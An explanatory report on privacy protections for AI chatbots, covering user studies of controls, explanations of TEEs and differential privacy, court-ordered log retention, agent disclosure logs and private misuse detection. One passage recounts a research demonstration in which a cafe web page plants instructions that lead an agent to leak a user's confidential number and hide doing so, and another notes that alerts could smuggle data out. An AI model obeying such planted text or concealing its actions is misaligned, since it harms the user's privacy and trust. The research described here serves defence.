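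Lawmakers face the same choice. The same study reports that a March 2026 White House framework relies on parents to protect children through "account controls", and argues that people often don't understand such controls well enough to take on that responsibility. The study's participants were adults choosing for themselves, so its evidence about parents is indirect, but Malki and colleagues' results are consistent with its argument.

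### Should protection be silent?

A designer could go further and protect people without telling them, so that lay users have nothing to find, misread or switch off by accident. The experiment gives this idea some support, since a short description of local processing or the training opt-out confused many people and frightened some. Encryption between the phone and the server already works this way, and asking users to approve it would not help them.

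People who don't know about a protection go on behaving as if they had none. A server that its operator can't read would have helped the woman in the reproductive health interviews who never asked about her miscarriage only if she had known about it and trusted it. Protections that users don't know about are also easier to remove, because users can't object to losing them.

The more serious problem is consent. A protection that only reduces what others can see doesn't need users' permission, but a new use of their data does, even if it comes with a protection. This was an issue in the dispute over Apple's Enhanced Visual Search. A provider that uses differential privacy when training on chats should still ask users first.

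A reasonable rule is to turn protection on without asking, ask before any new use of data, and explain both in the settings for curious users. For sensitive subjects, the product should show the explanation before the user types, because she has to decide what to share before she would think of looking in the settings.

### Testing a control

Asking people how protected they feel is a poor test. A team that relied on the ratings in the experiment would have kept the delete button and dropped local processing. A better test checks whether people can use the control, what they believe afterwards and what they do some weeks later.

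**Usability tests should start with tasks that don't name the control.** "Ask about this health problem so that your sister won't see it in your history" tests whether people know that the control exists and which one to choose, while "Turn on temporary chat" tests only whether they can find a named option in a menu. One task should involve undoing something, such as making the assistant forget a fact from last month. In ChatGPT, participants pass that task only if they delete both the saved memory and the chat.

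**Then ask what is still exposed.** The team should write the answers down in advance, with the engineers. For ChatGPT's temporary chat, the list might begin like this:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Will someone who opens the app tomorrow find this chat in the history? | No, unless you save it |
| Can the assistant use things that you told it before? | Yes, unless you chose "Unpersonalized" at the start |
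| Will the company have a copy next week? | It may, for up to 30 days |
| Can the company train on it? | Not while it stays temporary |

Malki and colleagues asked participants when each thing would happen, on a scale from "immediately" to "never". This method is worth copying because it identifies people who know that a company deletes chats but not how long it takes. The team should count overestimates and underestimates of protection separately. Participants who underestimate their protection may hold back and get a worse answer, but those who overestimate it may reveal something they can't take back.

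Small tests can also miss a mistaken belief. If 36% of users hold the belief, as with the opt-out, a test with five people has about an 11% chance of including no one who holds it. If 10% of users hold it, the chance is 59% with five people and 12% with twenty. Small tests are useful for finding confusing words. In a five-person pilot, Malki and colleagues found that some people had never heard of model training, so they added a definition. Estimating how many users misunderstand a control requires a survey.

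The sample should include people whom such studies tend to miss. Over 70% of Malki and colleagues' participants had a degree, but a team building for the public also needs older people, people with less schooling and people who share a phone. Like Malki and colleagues, the team should recruit them without mentioning privacy, or the study will mostly attract people who already care about it.

**The team should follow up with participants after some weeks.** People who use a control correctly in a test session may not do so in daily life. With participants' permission, the team can check whether their settings still match what they said they wanted, whether they have saved temporary chats or rated answers without realising the effect, and whether they can still answer the questions about exposure. It should also ask what they now tell the assistant that they didn't before. If they confide more,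 and their answers show that they misunderstand who can see it, the control has left them worse off.

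## Explain the protection without misleading

A description of a protection, like a control that people misunderstand, can leave them worse off by giving them the confidence to share things the protection doesn't cover. Researchers have tested this for TEEs and differential privacy, and lay users know little about either. In *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026) surveyed 966 American adults, and only about 7% had heard of TEEs. The product's own description is therefore probably the first one most users read.

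### Twelve explanations of a TEE

McCall and colleagues gathered 36 existing explanations from chip makers, news sites, forums and academic papers. They then wrote twelve of their own, each two or three sentences long, by combining these parts:

- an opening that defined a TEE as a way to run programs securely, in some versions adding that it uses a protected area of the computer, and in others that it works even if the rest of the computer isn't trustworthy
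- a middle sentence, in which the TEE isolated the program either "to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the program and data" or, more plainly, to let only authorised people view or change them
- in half of the versions, a last sentence about a specific threat: the TEE protects the data even when other software on the computer behaves maliciously

In the first survey, 469 people each imagined joining a medical study and buying a smart home device, with a TEE protecting their data in both cases. They read one of the twelve explanations and marked ten statements true or false. Five covered what a TEE does, such as whether an employee on an unrelated team could see the data. The other five covered what it doesn't do, such as whether a research team member could steal and sell the data.

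Participants got 86.5% of the answers right on what a TEE does and 71.5% on what it doesn't do. Guessing would have given 50%. They had the most trouble with the statement about theft. Although 87% knew the team could see their data, only 57% realised that someone on the team could sell it.

The sentence about malicious software helped most. With it, 87.8% of answers correctly rejected the claim that a disgruntled employee could reach the data by installing a malicious program, compared with 74.0% without it. Plain wording raised the share who knew that an unrelated employee couldn't see the data from 88.7% to 95.1%, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four scenarios. Each sentence mainly improved answers to the question it addressed.

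A second survey of 497 people used only plain explanations that named the threat, and gave a quarter of participants no explanation. Some participants also got a page of frequently asked questions (FAQ) about how TEEs work, either on its own screen for at least a minute or as expandable text. The results below average the published scores for each statement. The two groups of rows overlap because the researchers varied the explanation and the FAQ separately.

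| What participants received | Correct on what a TEE does | Correct on what it doesn't do |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74.7% | 72.3% |
| A short explanation | 84.8% | 73.6% |
| No FAQ | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| FAQ to expand | 83.7% | 71.4% |
| FAQ on its own screen | 84.3% | 71.6% |

People learned about the TEE's strengths from the short explanations, but almost nothing about its limits. The FAQ may even have obscured the limits. Without it, 70% realised that someone on the team could sell the data, compared with 55% to 60% with it. The evidence for harm is weaker than the averages suggest, because the drop was statistically significant for only two statements, each in a single scenario. But a company that added an FAQ to be more open could easily make its users overconfident.

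Some of the "correct" answers also overstate the protection TEEs give. McCall and colleagues marked the statement "We cannot be sure that a TEE is configured correctly" as false, because attestation can check the configuration. Only 36% of people without the FAQ agreed with them, compared with about 70% of those with it. But the auditors of WhatsApp's system found a settings file that an insider could have used to run extra software while every check still passed, so the people without the FAQ were closer to the truth on this point.

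### Better understanding, but no more willingness

The explanations hardly changed what people wanted to do. Across the scenarios in the first survey, 20% to 22% said they would definitely join the study or buy the device, and 50% to 56% said they might, whichever explanation they read. Only the plain wording made people feel significantly safer, and only in the smart light bulb scenario. In the second survey, neither the explanations nor the FAQ had a significant effect on willingness or on how safe people expected their data to be.

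Of the people who received some information, 80.3% said the use of a TEE made them feel their data was safe, compared with 52.3% of those who received none. But they didn't think better of the people handling the data or the reason for collecting it. Participants asked who was on the research team, what would happen to their data later and whether hackers could get in. In the second survey, 42 responses gave experience or knowledge of data breaches as a reason to feel unsafe.

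Musale and Lee's 2023 study of smart homes, which McCall and colleagues set out to build on, had a more encouraging result. People who understood TEEs were more comfortable with devices collecting their data. But Musale and Lee asked about comfort under specific conditions, such as whether the device notified people that it was collecting data, while McCall and colleagues asked about general willingness and safety. Musale and Lee also compared people who understood TEEs with people who didn't, and those groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they already liked technology. McCall and colleagues assigned explanations at random, which is a better test of whether explaining a TEE changes people's minds.

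Their result may not carry over to chatbots, though. In their scenarios, a small team could still read the data, and the company or hospital might use it for other projects, so the TEE did not protect against the people participants were asking about. A private chatbot mode that keeps out the provider's own staff does address that worry, so a good explanation of it might matter more.

These surveys also can't show whether people would notice a protection in daily use, because the researchers showed participants the explanation and paid them to read it. Someone asking a chatbot about a lump doesn't have that incentive.

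### What common descriptions of differential privacy lead people to expect

Differential privacy is harder to describe because companies use it in two main ways. In the local version, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, as in the survey with two coins, so the organisation never holds the true answer. In the central version, the organisation collects the true data and adds noise only to the results it publishes, so a hacker, an employee or a police officer with a court order could typically still get the true data.

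Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2023), in *I Need a Better Description*, collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic papers and condensed them into six typical ones. One called the method "the gold standard in data privacy", another said that Apple and Uber use it, and a third promised "almost no risk" to people who contribute their data. Most of the original descriptions didn't indicate which version of differential privacy they meant, so the six didn't either.

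The researchers then asked 1,208 people to imagine sharing their salary or medical records. Most read one of the six descriptions, and a comparison group read none. The "almost no risk" description multiplied by 2.6 the odds that people thought hackers couldn't get their data, and by 1.9 the odds that they thought the police couldn't. If 20 people in 100 would otherwise have believed the police couldn't get the data, about 32 would after reading that description. In the central version, they would be wrong, a dangerous mistake for the women in the reproductive health interviews who feared prosecution. The descriptions that mentioned a gold standard or famous companies nearly doubled the odds that people thought hackers couldn't get their data, although neither contained any information about hacking.

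Overall, participants' expectations were right for about half of the possible leaks under the central version and fewer than half under the local one. None of the descriptions made people more willing to share.

But people did respond to specific risks. In a separate survey of 1,216 people, Cummings and colleagues told participants how likely a particular leak was, without mentioning any technology. Among those who cared about hacking, the odds of sharing were about three times as high for people told there was no risk as for people told the risk was higher than that of a break-in to their bank account. Users seem to care about what a protection prevents, which descriptions of the technology rarely include.

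### Labels that list who can see the data

Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues built on this finding in *Models Matter* (2025). They began with interviews in which 24 people looked at metaphors, diagrams or labels. The diagrams, which showed a "privacy barrier" between the published reports and the stored data, did worst. Hackers were shown on the same side as the data, yet two of the four people who saw the central version still said the barrier would stop hackers.

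The labels resembled the nutrition tables on food. Each of the five rows named a group that might see the data: viewers of published charts, hackers, police with a court order, employees and partner organisations. The columns showed whether that group could see it with and without the protection.

Smart and colleagues then tested labels and written explanations on 698 people, who answered five questions about who could learn their medical history. People who saw a label got about one more question right than people who read the best explanation from earlier research. Describing the process, in which the organisation randomly modifies the data, worked no better than that earlier explanation.

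The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favours the labels because their rows match the questions. This is a reasonable criticism of the effect's size, but it matters less if the questions cover what people need to know. A bigger weakness is that the labels present each protection as complete. The researchers assumed a small epsilon, and with a large one the claim "will not be able to see your information" could be false.

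People were poor judges of their own understanding. Combining a metaphor with an account of the process made them more confident that they understood, but they didn't answer more questions correctly. In a 2024 version of the paper, Smart and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.085 between confidence and correct answers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Asking users whether an explanation is clear therefore reveals very little about whether they understood it.

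### Metaphors, numbers and symbols

Metaphors can get one idea across quickly. An interviewee in Smart and colleagues' study described deniability well by comparing differential privacy to cracking a rotten egg without knowing which hen laid it, so that "I can't blame the chicken". Karegar and colleagues found that metaphors can help people see that random changes protect them and make the results less accurate, but can also create misconceptions. They also found that people who associated differential privacy with encryption trusted it more, which is a problem because the central version doesn't hide data from the organisation that holds it.

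Numbers allow more precision. Franzen and colleagues found that putting figures on the risk can improve comprehension, but people who are less comfortable with numbers often struggle to follow them. Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, found that people were more willing to share data as epsilon fell, so explaining the number can affect their decisions.

Symbols can mislead too. Google's Chrome browser moved away from its padlock because some people thought it meant that a website was safe, when it showed only that the connection was. Some of Smart and colleagues' interviewees read green as "protected", while others wanted red for protection because, to them, it meant that the data had been stopped. Brave's green label for a verified TEE could cause the same misunderstandings.

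### Informed consent or persuasion?

One view is that people can't consent to something they misunderstand, so a provider owes them an accurate explanation. For example, someone who believes that differential privacy stops the police from getting her data may agree to share data she would otherwise have kept private. European data protection law requires organisations to explain clearly how they use personal data.

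The opposing view is that explanations mostly serve the company. It chooses which facts to mention, and true statements about a protection's strengths can leave people with a false picture of the protection as a whole. McCall and colleagues initially hypothesized that understanding TEEs would increase trust. They ended up agreeing with participants who thought that a TEE alone didn't show that their data was safe, and concluded that experts should make decisions about TEEs.

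The experiments partly support both sides. Explanations haven't persuaded many people to share or buy, so the fear of manipulation seems exaggerated. But they have led people to believe in protections that don't exist, and that false sense of safety could be enough for someone already using a chatbot to reveal one more detail.

The two views also concern different parts of an explanation. To consent, a user needs to know who can still see her data, but not how the technology works. In Smart and colleagues' survey, compared with people who saw only a label, those who also saw a description of the process had about twice the odds of trusting the organisation more, but did no better on the comprehension questions. The difference in trust disappeared when the researchers added a metaphor, so it may have been chance. Still, many interviewees wanted to know how the protection worked, and refusing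 to tell them would look evasive. A provider should include a short description of the process only if outsiders have been able to check that it works as described.

A company might worry that listing the limits will drive people away. In the same survey, the odds of sharing records were about half as high for people who saw only a label as for people who read the earlier explanation, although this difference was just short of statistical significance. Smart and colleagues don't count a lower sharing rate as failure, because they hope that a patient who fears the police would refuse to share under the central version.

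### One product, two notices

Suppose a chatbot has a private mode that runs in a TEE. The servers keep no copy of a chat, and the history stays on the user's phone. Web search is on by default. The provider would also like to publish statistics on what people ask about, using differential privacy with a small epsilon, and would do the counting inside the TEE. A marketing team might write this notice:

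> **Private mode.** A Trusted Execution Environment with hardware-backed attestation keeps your chats confidential and protects them from tampering. We also use differential privacy, the gold standard in data protection, which leading technology companies rely on. You can ask anything with almost no risk.

A better notice would answer the question that the woman with the lump is likely to have.

> **Who can read this chat?**
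>
> | Who | Can they read it? |
> |---|---|
> | Anyone who can unlock your phone | Yes, until you delete the chat |
> | Search companies | They get a short search based on your question, without your name. You can turn search off |
> | Police with a court order | We have no copy to give them, but they may be able to search your phone |
> | Our staff | Not through our systems. Someone who physically tampered with a server might be able to |
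> | Hackers | We designed the server to keep your chat hidden even if they infect its other software. New flaws are possible |
>
> **How it works.** A sealed-off part of our server answers your question and then deletes it. Your phone checks the server's software before it sends anything.
>
> **May we count the topic of this chat?** We would add it to totals that we publish. Our staff would not see the chat, and we change the totals slightly so that they reveal very little about you. *Yes / No*

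Each change has some evidence behind it, though some of it is thin.

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Lists people instead of technologies | Labels added about one correct answer in five for Smart and colleagues |
| States the limits outright, with the most likely reader first | In the surveys by McCall and colleagues, people learned what the text told them and often failed to work out the rest. Nobody tested the order |
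| Drops "gold standard" and the famous companies | Both nearly doubled the odds of believing that hackers couldn't get the data, according to Cummings and colleagues |
| Drops "almost no risk" | Cummings and colleagues found that it raised false hopes about hackers and the police |
| Drops "Trusted" | A few of the participants surveyed by McCall and colleagues became suspicious. One mocked the wording as "trust me, bro there's an acronym" |
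| Names infected software as a threat | Correct answers about malicious programs rose from 74.0% to 87.8% for McCall and colleagues |
| Replaces "attestation" and "integrity" with plain words | Plain wording helped with one question, and 13 people asked McCall and colleagues for something less technical |
| Adds two sentences on how it works | Interviewees asked Smart and colleagues for this, and it may increase trust |
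| Asks separately about statistics | People take differential privacy to cover far more than published figures, as Cummings and colleagues found |

The better notice is several times as long as the poor one, and some people won't finish it. Smart and colleagues heard from people who wanted more detail and others who wanted less. The app could show the table when someone first opens private mode, then keep it one tap away. It could also repeat the row about search just before the chatbot searches.

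A team should test a notice like this against no notice, and judge it mainly by whether people can name who could still read the chat. A notice that improves only people's answers about the protection's strengths has the same fault as the FAQ.

The rows also have to stay true. Smart and colleagues point out that the privacy labels on iPhone apps are sometimes wrong, partly because developers struggle to fill them in accurately. If the provider later started backing up histories to its own servers, the row about the police would become false. The engineer who changes the software may never have seen the notice, so checking the table should be part of releasing each new version.

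## Look for what the technology leaves exposed

An accurate notice has to list the people who can still read a chat, usually starting with anyone who can unlock the phone, and no PET can stop that person from reading it.

### The unlocked phone

Some PETs move more of the risk onto the phone. If the history stays on the user's device, as with Bel-0, the provider's staff can't read it, but a partner who knows the passcode can. Redaction doesn't protect against that partner either, because a tool like Rescriber puts the real names back on the screen.

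Someone snooping on a borrowed phone can also ask the assistant what it knows about its user, without searching the history. If the assistant has saved a memory of the scan, it may mention the scan in its answer or while helping with something else. In ChatGPT, deleting the original chat wouldn't prevent this.

Designers can make snooping harder with an app lock that doesn't use the phone's passcode, notifications that show no text, and chats that disappear when the user closes them. A lock works against a curious child, but a woman's controlling partner may demand the code, and may take a locked folder as proof that she is hiding something. For her, a chat that leaves no trace is safer than a locked one, but she also loses the answer, which she may want to reread before her appointment.

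### What a court can demand

In 2025 a copyright lawsuit temporarily overrode OpenAI's promise to delete chats. The New York Times and other news organisations, which are suing the company, wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, this included deleted and temporary chats. OpenAI objected that the order weakened protections its users expected. A more senior judge, Sidney Stein, rejected the objection and suggested that the user agreement already allowed OpenAI to keep data for legal proceedings.

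The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains named by the news organisations. So OpenAI may still hold a chat that an American deleted in July 2025, but the order no longer requires it to hold one that a Briton deleted then.

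The news organisations also won access to chats. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million logs with identifying details removed. In December she refused to reconsider, because OpenAI had not shown that users' privacy was at risk when a protective order also covered the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). The district court upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, Data Privacy and Security Insider reported. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs that predated its filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI and accused it of hiding and destroying evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*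 (2026).

The danger to any one user is probably small, because the lawyers are looking for news articles and the protective order restricts what they can do with the rest. But the woman's message could still identify her even if it contains no names. People who had chosen temporary chat, the most private mode, had no part in the lawsuit and no say in the outcome. A prosecutor investigating one woman could also ask for her account by name, and removing identifying details would not protect her then.

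One remedy is to give conversations with AI legal protection. Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, compares them to conversations with a doctor or lawyer, which are already protected. Altman runs OpenAI, and this protection would spare the company demands like these, but it would also help users.

PETs can help here without any change in the law. Wang's order applied to logs that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted. A stateless server like the ones behind Incognito Chat creates no log of the conversation, so there is nothing to preserve. A court could still demand the phone, or ask any company that received part of the conversation for that part.

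### What an agent sends out

Suppose the woman asks an AI agent to book her scan. It has to give the clinic her name, her date of birth and the reason for the visit, and the confirmation goes to her email provider. If the agent adds "breast clinic, 10.30" to a calendar that she shares with colleagues, her manager will know about the scan. All of this would happen even if the agent ran in a flawless TEE, because the task involves sending data out.

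Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, accept that data has to leave and try to make sure that it can't leave secretly. They published the design, called CORDE, in November 2026. It works like this:

1. **The agent prepares to send something.** The software holds it back and writes a log entry with the exact contents, the recipient and the reason.
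2. **A separate service stores the entry.** This service runs in its own TEE. It gives the entry the next number in that user's log and confirms that it has stored it.
3. **The software sends what it recorded.** If the confirmation doesn't arrive, nothing goes out.
4. **The user asks for the log.** The service signs the number of the latest entry. If that number is 40 and entry 17 is missing, the user's software reports an error.

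Before the user sends anything, her software checks that the agent writes to the same log she will read, so the provider also can't keep one log for itself and show her another.

Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the design with a request for a cafe's opening hours. A user gives the agent a confidential reference number, tells it not to send the number to outside services, and later asks when the cafe is open. The cafe's web page contains instructions for the agent to open a second address that includes the reference number, as a "verification" step, and not to mention doing so. The agent opens the address and tells the user only that the cafe is open from 7 am to 7 pm.

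Nothing in that answer suggests a problem, but the log contains the second request, including the number. The user can report the leak to the provider without repeating the number. A second agent, also running inside the TEE, reads the saved conversation, traces the leak to the web page and writes a report that omits the number. The system also logs this report before the provider receives it.

The log adds very little delay. Across 723 test tasks, the average time rose from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or about half a percent. Each task involved about 18.5 requests to outside services, and recording each one took 43 milliseconds, so recording them took 0.8 seconds per task. The percentage is low partly because the model is slow. If an agent did the same work ten times as fast, the log would account for about 5% of the wait, which most people still wouldn't notice.

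### Would lay users read the log?

Probably very few users would check these entries. At 18.5 entries per task, giving an agent five tasks a day would produce about 650 entries a week. The entry that shows the leak in the cafe example is also hard to understand. It lists the recipient only as a numbered third party and the reason as "execute the model-selected external tool". Nobody has tested whether a lay user would notice the problem, because the demonstration used a script in place of a user. Few people in the reproductive health interviews had used even their chatbot's privacy settings, which are much easier to read.

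This weakens the design's security as well as its convenience. Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider won't misbehave where users could catch it. For instance, a provider could record data in a code that only it can read, but the researchers expect the risk of later scrutiny to deter it. That risk is low if nobody reads the logs.

Public logs of server software have the same weakness, but one expert can read a public log for everyone. A disclosure log is private, so only the woman can read hers. A researcher could open an account and study its log, which would reveal a provider leaking everyone's data but not an attack aimed only at her.

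A small model on her phone could read the log for her, compare each entry with what she has marked as private, and tell her in plain words that the assistant sent her reference number to a site she hadn't asked for. But by then the site would already have the number, and Shiina and colleagues' design excludes what recipients do with it.

Asking users before sending their data would prevent some leaks. OpenAI takes a preventive approach with dots, the always-on agents it introduced in September 2026. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users set and a separate check before a dot acts. Too many questions would teach people to tap "yes" without reading, so an agent should probably search freely when the query contains nothing personal, and ask before it sends health or money details to a new recipient. The log would then be for cases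 where the agent failed to ask.

### What a model can guess

A model can also guess facts that the user never stated. PETs don't stop this, because a model that can answer her question can also draw conclusions from it.

Monteiro and colleagues (May 2026) built a tool that shows people these guesses. It extracts the facts a person stated in her ChatGPT history, then infers what else is likely to be true. In one example, a user asks for help with a sick note and mentions that she has a fever again but can finish some work for a client that night. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she feels under pressure to work while sick.

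The 18 participants judged 215 guesses based on their own chats, about 12 each. They were more curious than upset, although most found at least one guess uncomfortable. Some of these guesses were wrong or gave a distorted picture. Others were right but revealed something the participant didn't want the system to know. Some people wanted to correct or remove a guess, while others didn't mind it as long as they could restrict who used it.

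Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were generally comfortable with the provider making and using guesses, even if they described themselves as very concerned about privacy. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using those guesses. Tran and colleagues found that the recipient made no significant difference, but their participants rated invented scenarios. Monteiro and colleagues asked people about their own lives and compared the company they already used with outsiders.

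The study may make people look more relaxed than they are. Participants were regular ChatGPT users willing to upload their history to a research tool, and the guesses they saw had no consequences for them. A woman might be curious when a researcher shows her a guess that she fears cancer, but feel quite differently when she sees the same guess in an advertisement.

PETs can still control where a guess goes, which seems to be what most of these people cared about. If the server keeps nothing, the guess is deleted along with the question, but it can spread if the assistant has a memory or passes data to connected apps. Deleting a single guess may not help, because the model can make it again from the remaining chats. A setting that tells the model not to guess about health would be a promise from the provider, which would have to train or instruct the model to obey it.

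### Detecting misuse without reading chats

Providers also read chats to find people who are planning harm. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for its referrals, so it is hard to know whether the number is high. A provider that can't read chats can't make these referrals in the usual way.

Software that checks each message separately and stores nothing would miss some threats. In The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI's Aleah Houze gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access and which security tools could detect it. Each question could come from a researcher, but together they may point to a planned attack.

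In response, Anthropic now stores messages to and from its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for at least 30 days, and longer if a safety investigation or the law requires it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule on every platform, including the consumer apps. The change mattered most to businesses whose contracts had let them use Claude with no storage. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic expected these businesses to dislike the change but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

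OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) describes Private Safety Processing, an attempt to detect risky activity without giving OpenAI access to customers' conversations. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related conversations, which stay on the customer's own computers or are stored on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but doesn't see the text. A customer who thinks the alarm was false can share the conversation. The one exception is images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for staff to review because the law requires it to report them.

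The information leaked through a limited signal can add up. If each alert has 16 possible values, it can carry 4 bits of information. Over 1,000 reviews, dishonest software could use the alerts to smuggle out 4,000 bits, or about 500 characters of text. Shiina and colleagues call this build-up an open issue and suggest that a log like CORDE's could expose it.

The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. OpenAI began rolling out its system on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. The same month, Anthropic announced an alternative to its rule. As Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes it, a business can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, and alerts go to the business without review by Anthropic's staff. Until this is ready, eligible customers can use the newest models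 with no storage. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November OpenAI started testing Private Inference, which runs its models in TEEs, with a small group of business customers.

| Arrangement | Who can use it | Where the chats stay | Who can read a flagged chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | The default for everyone who uses its most capable models | Anthropic's systems | Anthropic |
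| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Eligible businesses, in phases from autumn 2026 | The business's own cloud account, if it chooses | The business |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Eligible businesses and developers | The customer's computers, or OpenAI's under the customer's keys | The customer |
| ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Anyone | OpenAI's systems | OpenAI's authorised staff and contractors |

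Lay users are in the last row. Axios reported that OpenAI's scheme doesn't cover consumer plans, whose data settings haven't changed. Banks and hospitals, which have lawyers and security teams, have negotiated protections that AI companies don't offer at any price to a woman asking a chatbot about a lump.

The business schemes could even make things worse for some workers. If the woman asks her question through a work account, "the customer" is her employer. The alerts concern serious misuse such as cyberattacks, so a question about a lump shouldn't trigger one. But her employer would store the conversation and hold the encryption keys, and she wanted to keep it from her manager.

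These schemes would also be hard to adapt for consumer services. A business can investigate its own alerts, but in a consumer service the customer is also the person under suspicion. A TEE could run the safety check inside the protected server, refuse dangerous requests and show a crisis helpline when someone talks about suicide. But a server that keeps no chat history couldn't connect Monday's question with Thursday's unless the phone sent the earlier chats, which an attacker would delete.

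In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, and lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved challenges. Appeals are a particular problem for lay users, because a person the software wrongly flags may have to hand over the conversation the system kept private. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how much misuse its method catches, so outsiders can't tell how much safety, if any, it gives up. A reasonable compromise for consumer chats would be to run automated checks on every chat, let staff open one only after a serious alert, and record each opening in a log the user can see.

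### What a company can do without reading anything

Some critics think that focusing on who can read the data misses the larger problem. A company could run its whole advertising system inside a TEE. Software would guess from the woman's question that she is frightened and show her an advertisement for an expensive genetic test, without any employee seeing her words. The privacy guarantee would hold, but the company would still have used her fear to sell her something. OpenAI's policy bars ads next to health conversations, but OpenAI could change that policy.

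Michael Veale, a law scholar at University College London, made this kind of argument in 2020 about the contact-tracing system that Apple and Google built into phones during the pandemic. Veale had helped design a similar system and thought the privacy protections were good, but he objected that the two companies controlled the phones' software and could therefore decide what a government's health app was able to do. Elizabeth Renieris, a lawyer who writes about technology and human rights, has similarly warned that PETs can reduce privacy to data security and strengthen the large companies that can afford to build them.

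Google's keyboard gives the critics some support. Once TEEs could protect the text that people typed, Google began collecting the text itself. Google decided for its users that better protection made more collection acceptable.

PETs can also make it harder to hold a company to account. Veale, Reuben Binns and Jef Ausloos pointed out in 2018 that Apple stored recordings of Siri requests under a random identifier. This protected users, but it also let Apple tell people who asked for their recordings that it couldn't find them. A regulator would have similar difficulty checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice if nobody can read the chats.

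Supporters of PETs can reply that law and technology deal with different failures. Only the law can forbid a company to use fear to sell a test, because the sealed server would run that program like any other. But in 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep users' deleted chats, and a server that stored nothing would have protected those users. Technology also protects people better against a thief, or a company that quietly breaks its own policy, because the victims may never find out and so can't sue.

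This reply is correct, but it doesn't address Renieris's worry that a company will cite the technology to argue against a proposed law. Evaluators can guard against that by asking what the program inside the protected server is allowed to do with a message besides answer it. Attestation helps because a regulator who can't read the chats can still check the published software for code that picks advertisements, though the model itself is harder to inspect.

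## Judge finished products against the requirements

Message encryption is the closest precedent for private AI. Ordinary people have been able to encrypt their email since the 1990s, but very few did. In 2016 WhatsApp encrypted the messages of about a billion people, most of whom saw little more than a short notice in their chats. The mathematics already existed, so the difference came mainly from design.

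### Why people failed with PGP

PGP, the best-known program for encrypting email, gives each user a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with a user's public key, but only that user's private key can decrypt it. Two colleagues who want to exchange secret messages therefore need each other's public keys.

*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, published by Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar in 1999, tested whether people could sign and encrypt email with PGP 5.0, a version with neat buttons and menus. All twelve participants had been to college and had used email for some time, but none could explain the difference between a public and a private key. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to email the candidate's itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five colleagues. The researchers played the colleagues and wrote back when a message arrived unencrypted or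 encrypted with the wrong key.

Four of the twelve participants succeeded. Seven at first encrypted the message with only their own public key, so their colleagues couldn't open it. Another created a key pair for each colleague instead of for himself. Three accidentally sent the itinerary unencrypted. One of the four who succeeded then spent 25 minutes trying to open an encrypted reply and failed.

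One of the three people who leaked the itinerary seems to have believed that PGP would encrypt his message automatically. PGP did not do this, but WhatsApp has since 2016.

Twelve people is a small sample, but a newer tool did no better. BuzzFeed News described a 2015 follow-up in which pairs of people tried Mailvelope, a PGP tool that works inside webmail. Nine pairs failed, and only one of the nine got as far as exchanging public keys. One participant said that in real life, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

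### What WhatsApp changed, and what it left open

WhatsApp adopted the messaging app Signal's protocol, according to Gizmodo's *Signal’s Founder Turns His Attention to AI’s Privacy Problem*. The table compares the work each system leaves to its user.

| Job | PGP 5.0 | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Making keys | The user creates a pair and chooses a pass phrase | The app does it |
| Getting the other person's key | The user searches a key server or asks by email | The app fetches it |
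| Encrypting | The user chooses it for each email | The app encrypts every message |
| Learning the software | The user adds it to her email program | She already has the app |
| Checking that a key belongs to the right person | The user reads labels that rate each key | The user can compare a code with the other person |
| Keeping a backup | The user copies her key files | Cloud backups are encrypted end to end only if she turns that on |

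Handling keys automatically probably mattered most, because keys caused most of the failures in 1999. Automating encryption itself may matter less. Researchers later compared two versions of an encrypted webmail tool, one that encrypted automatically and one that left it to the user, and people did equally well with both.

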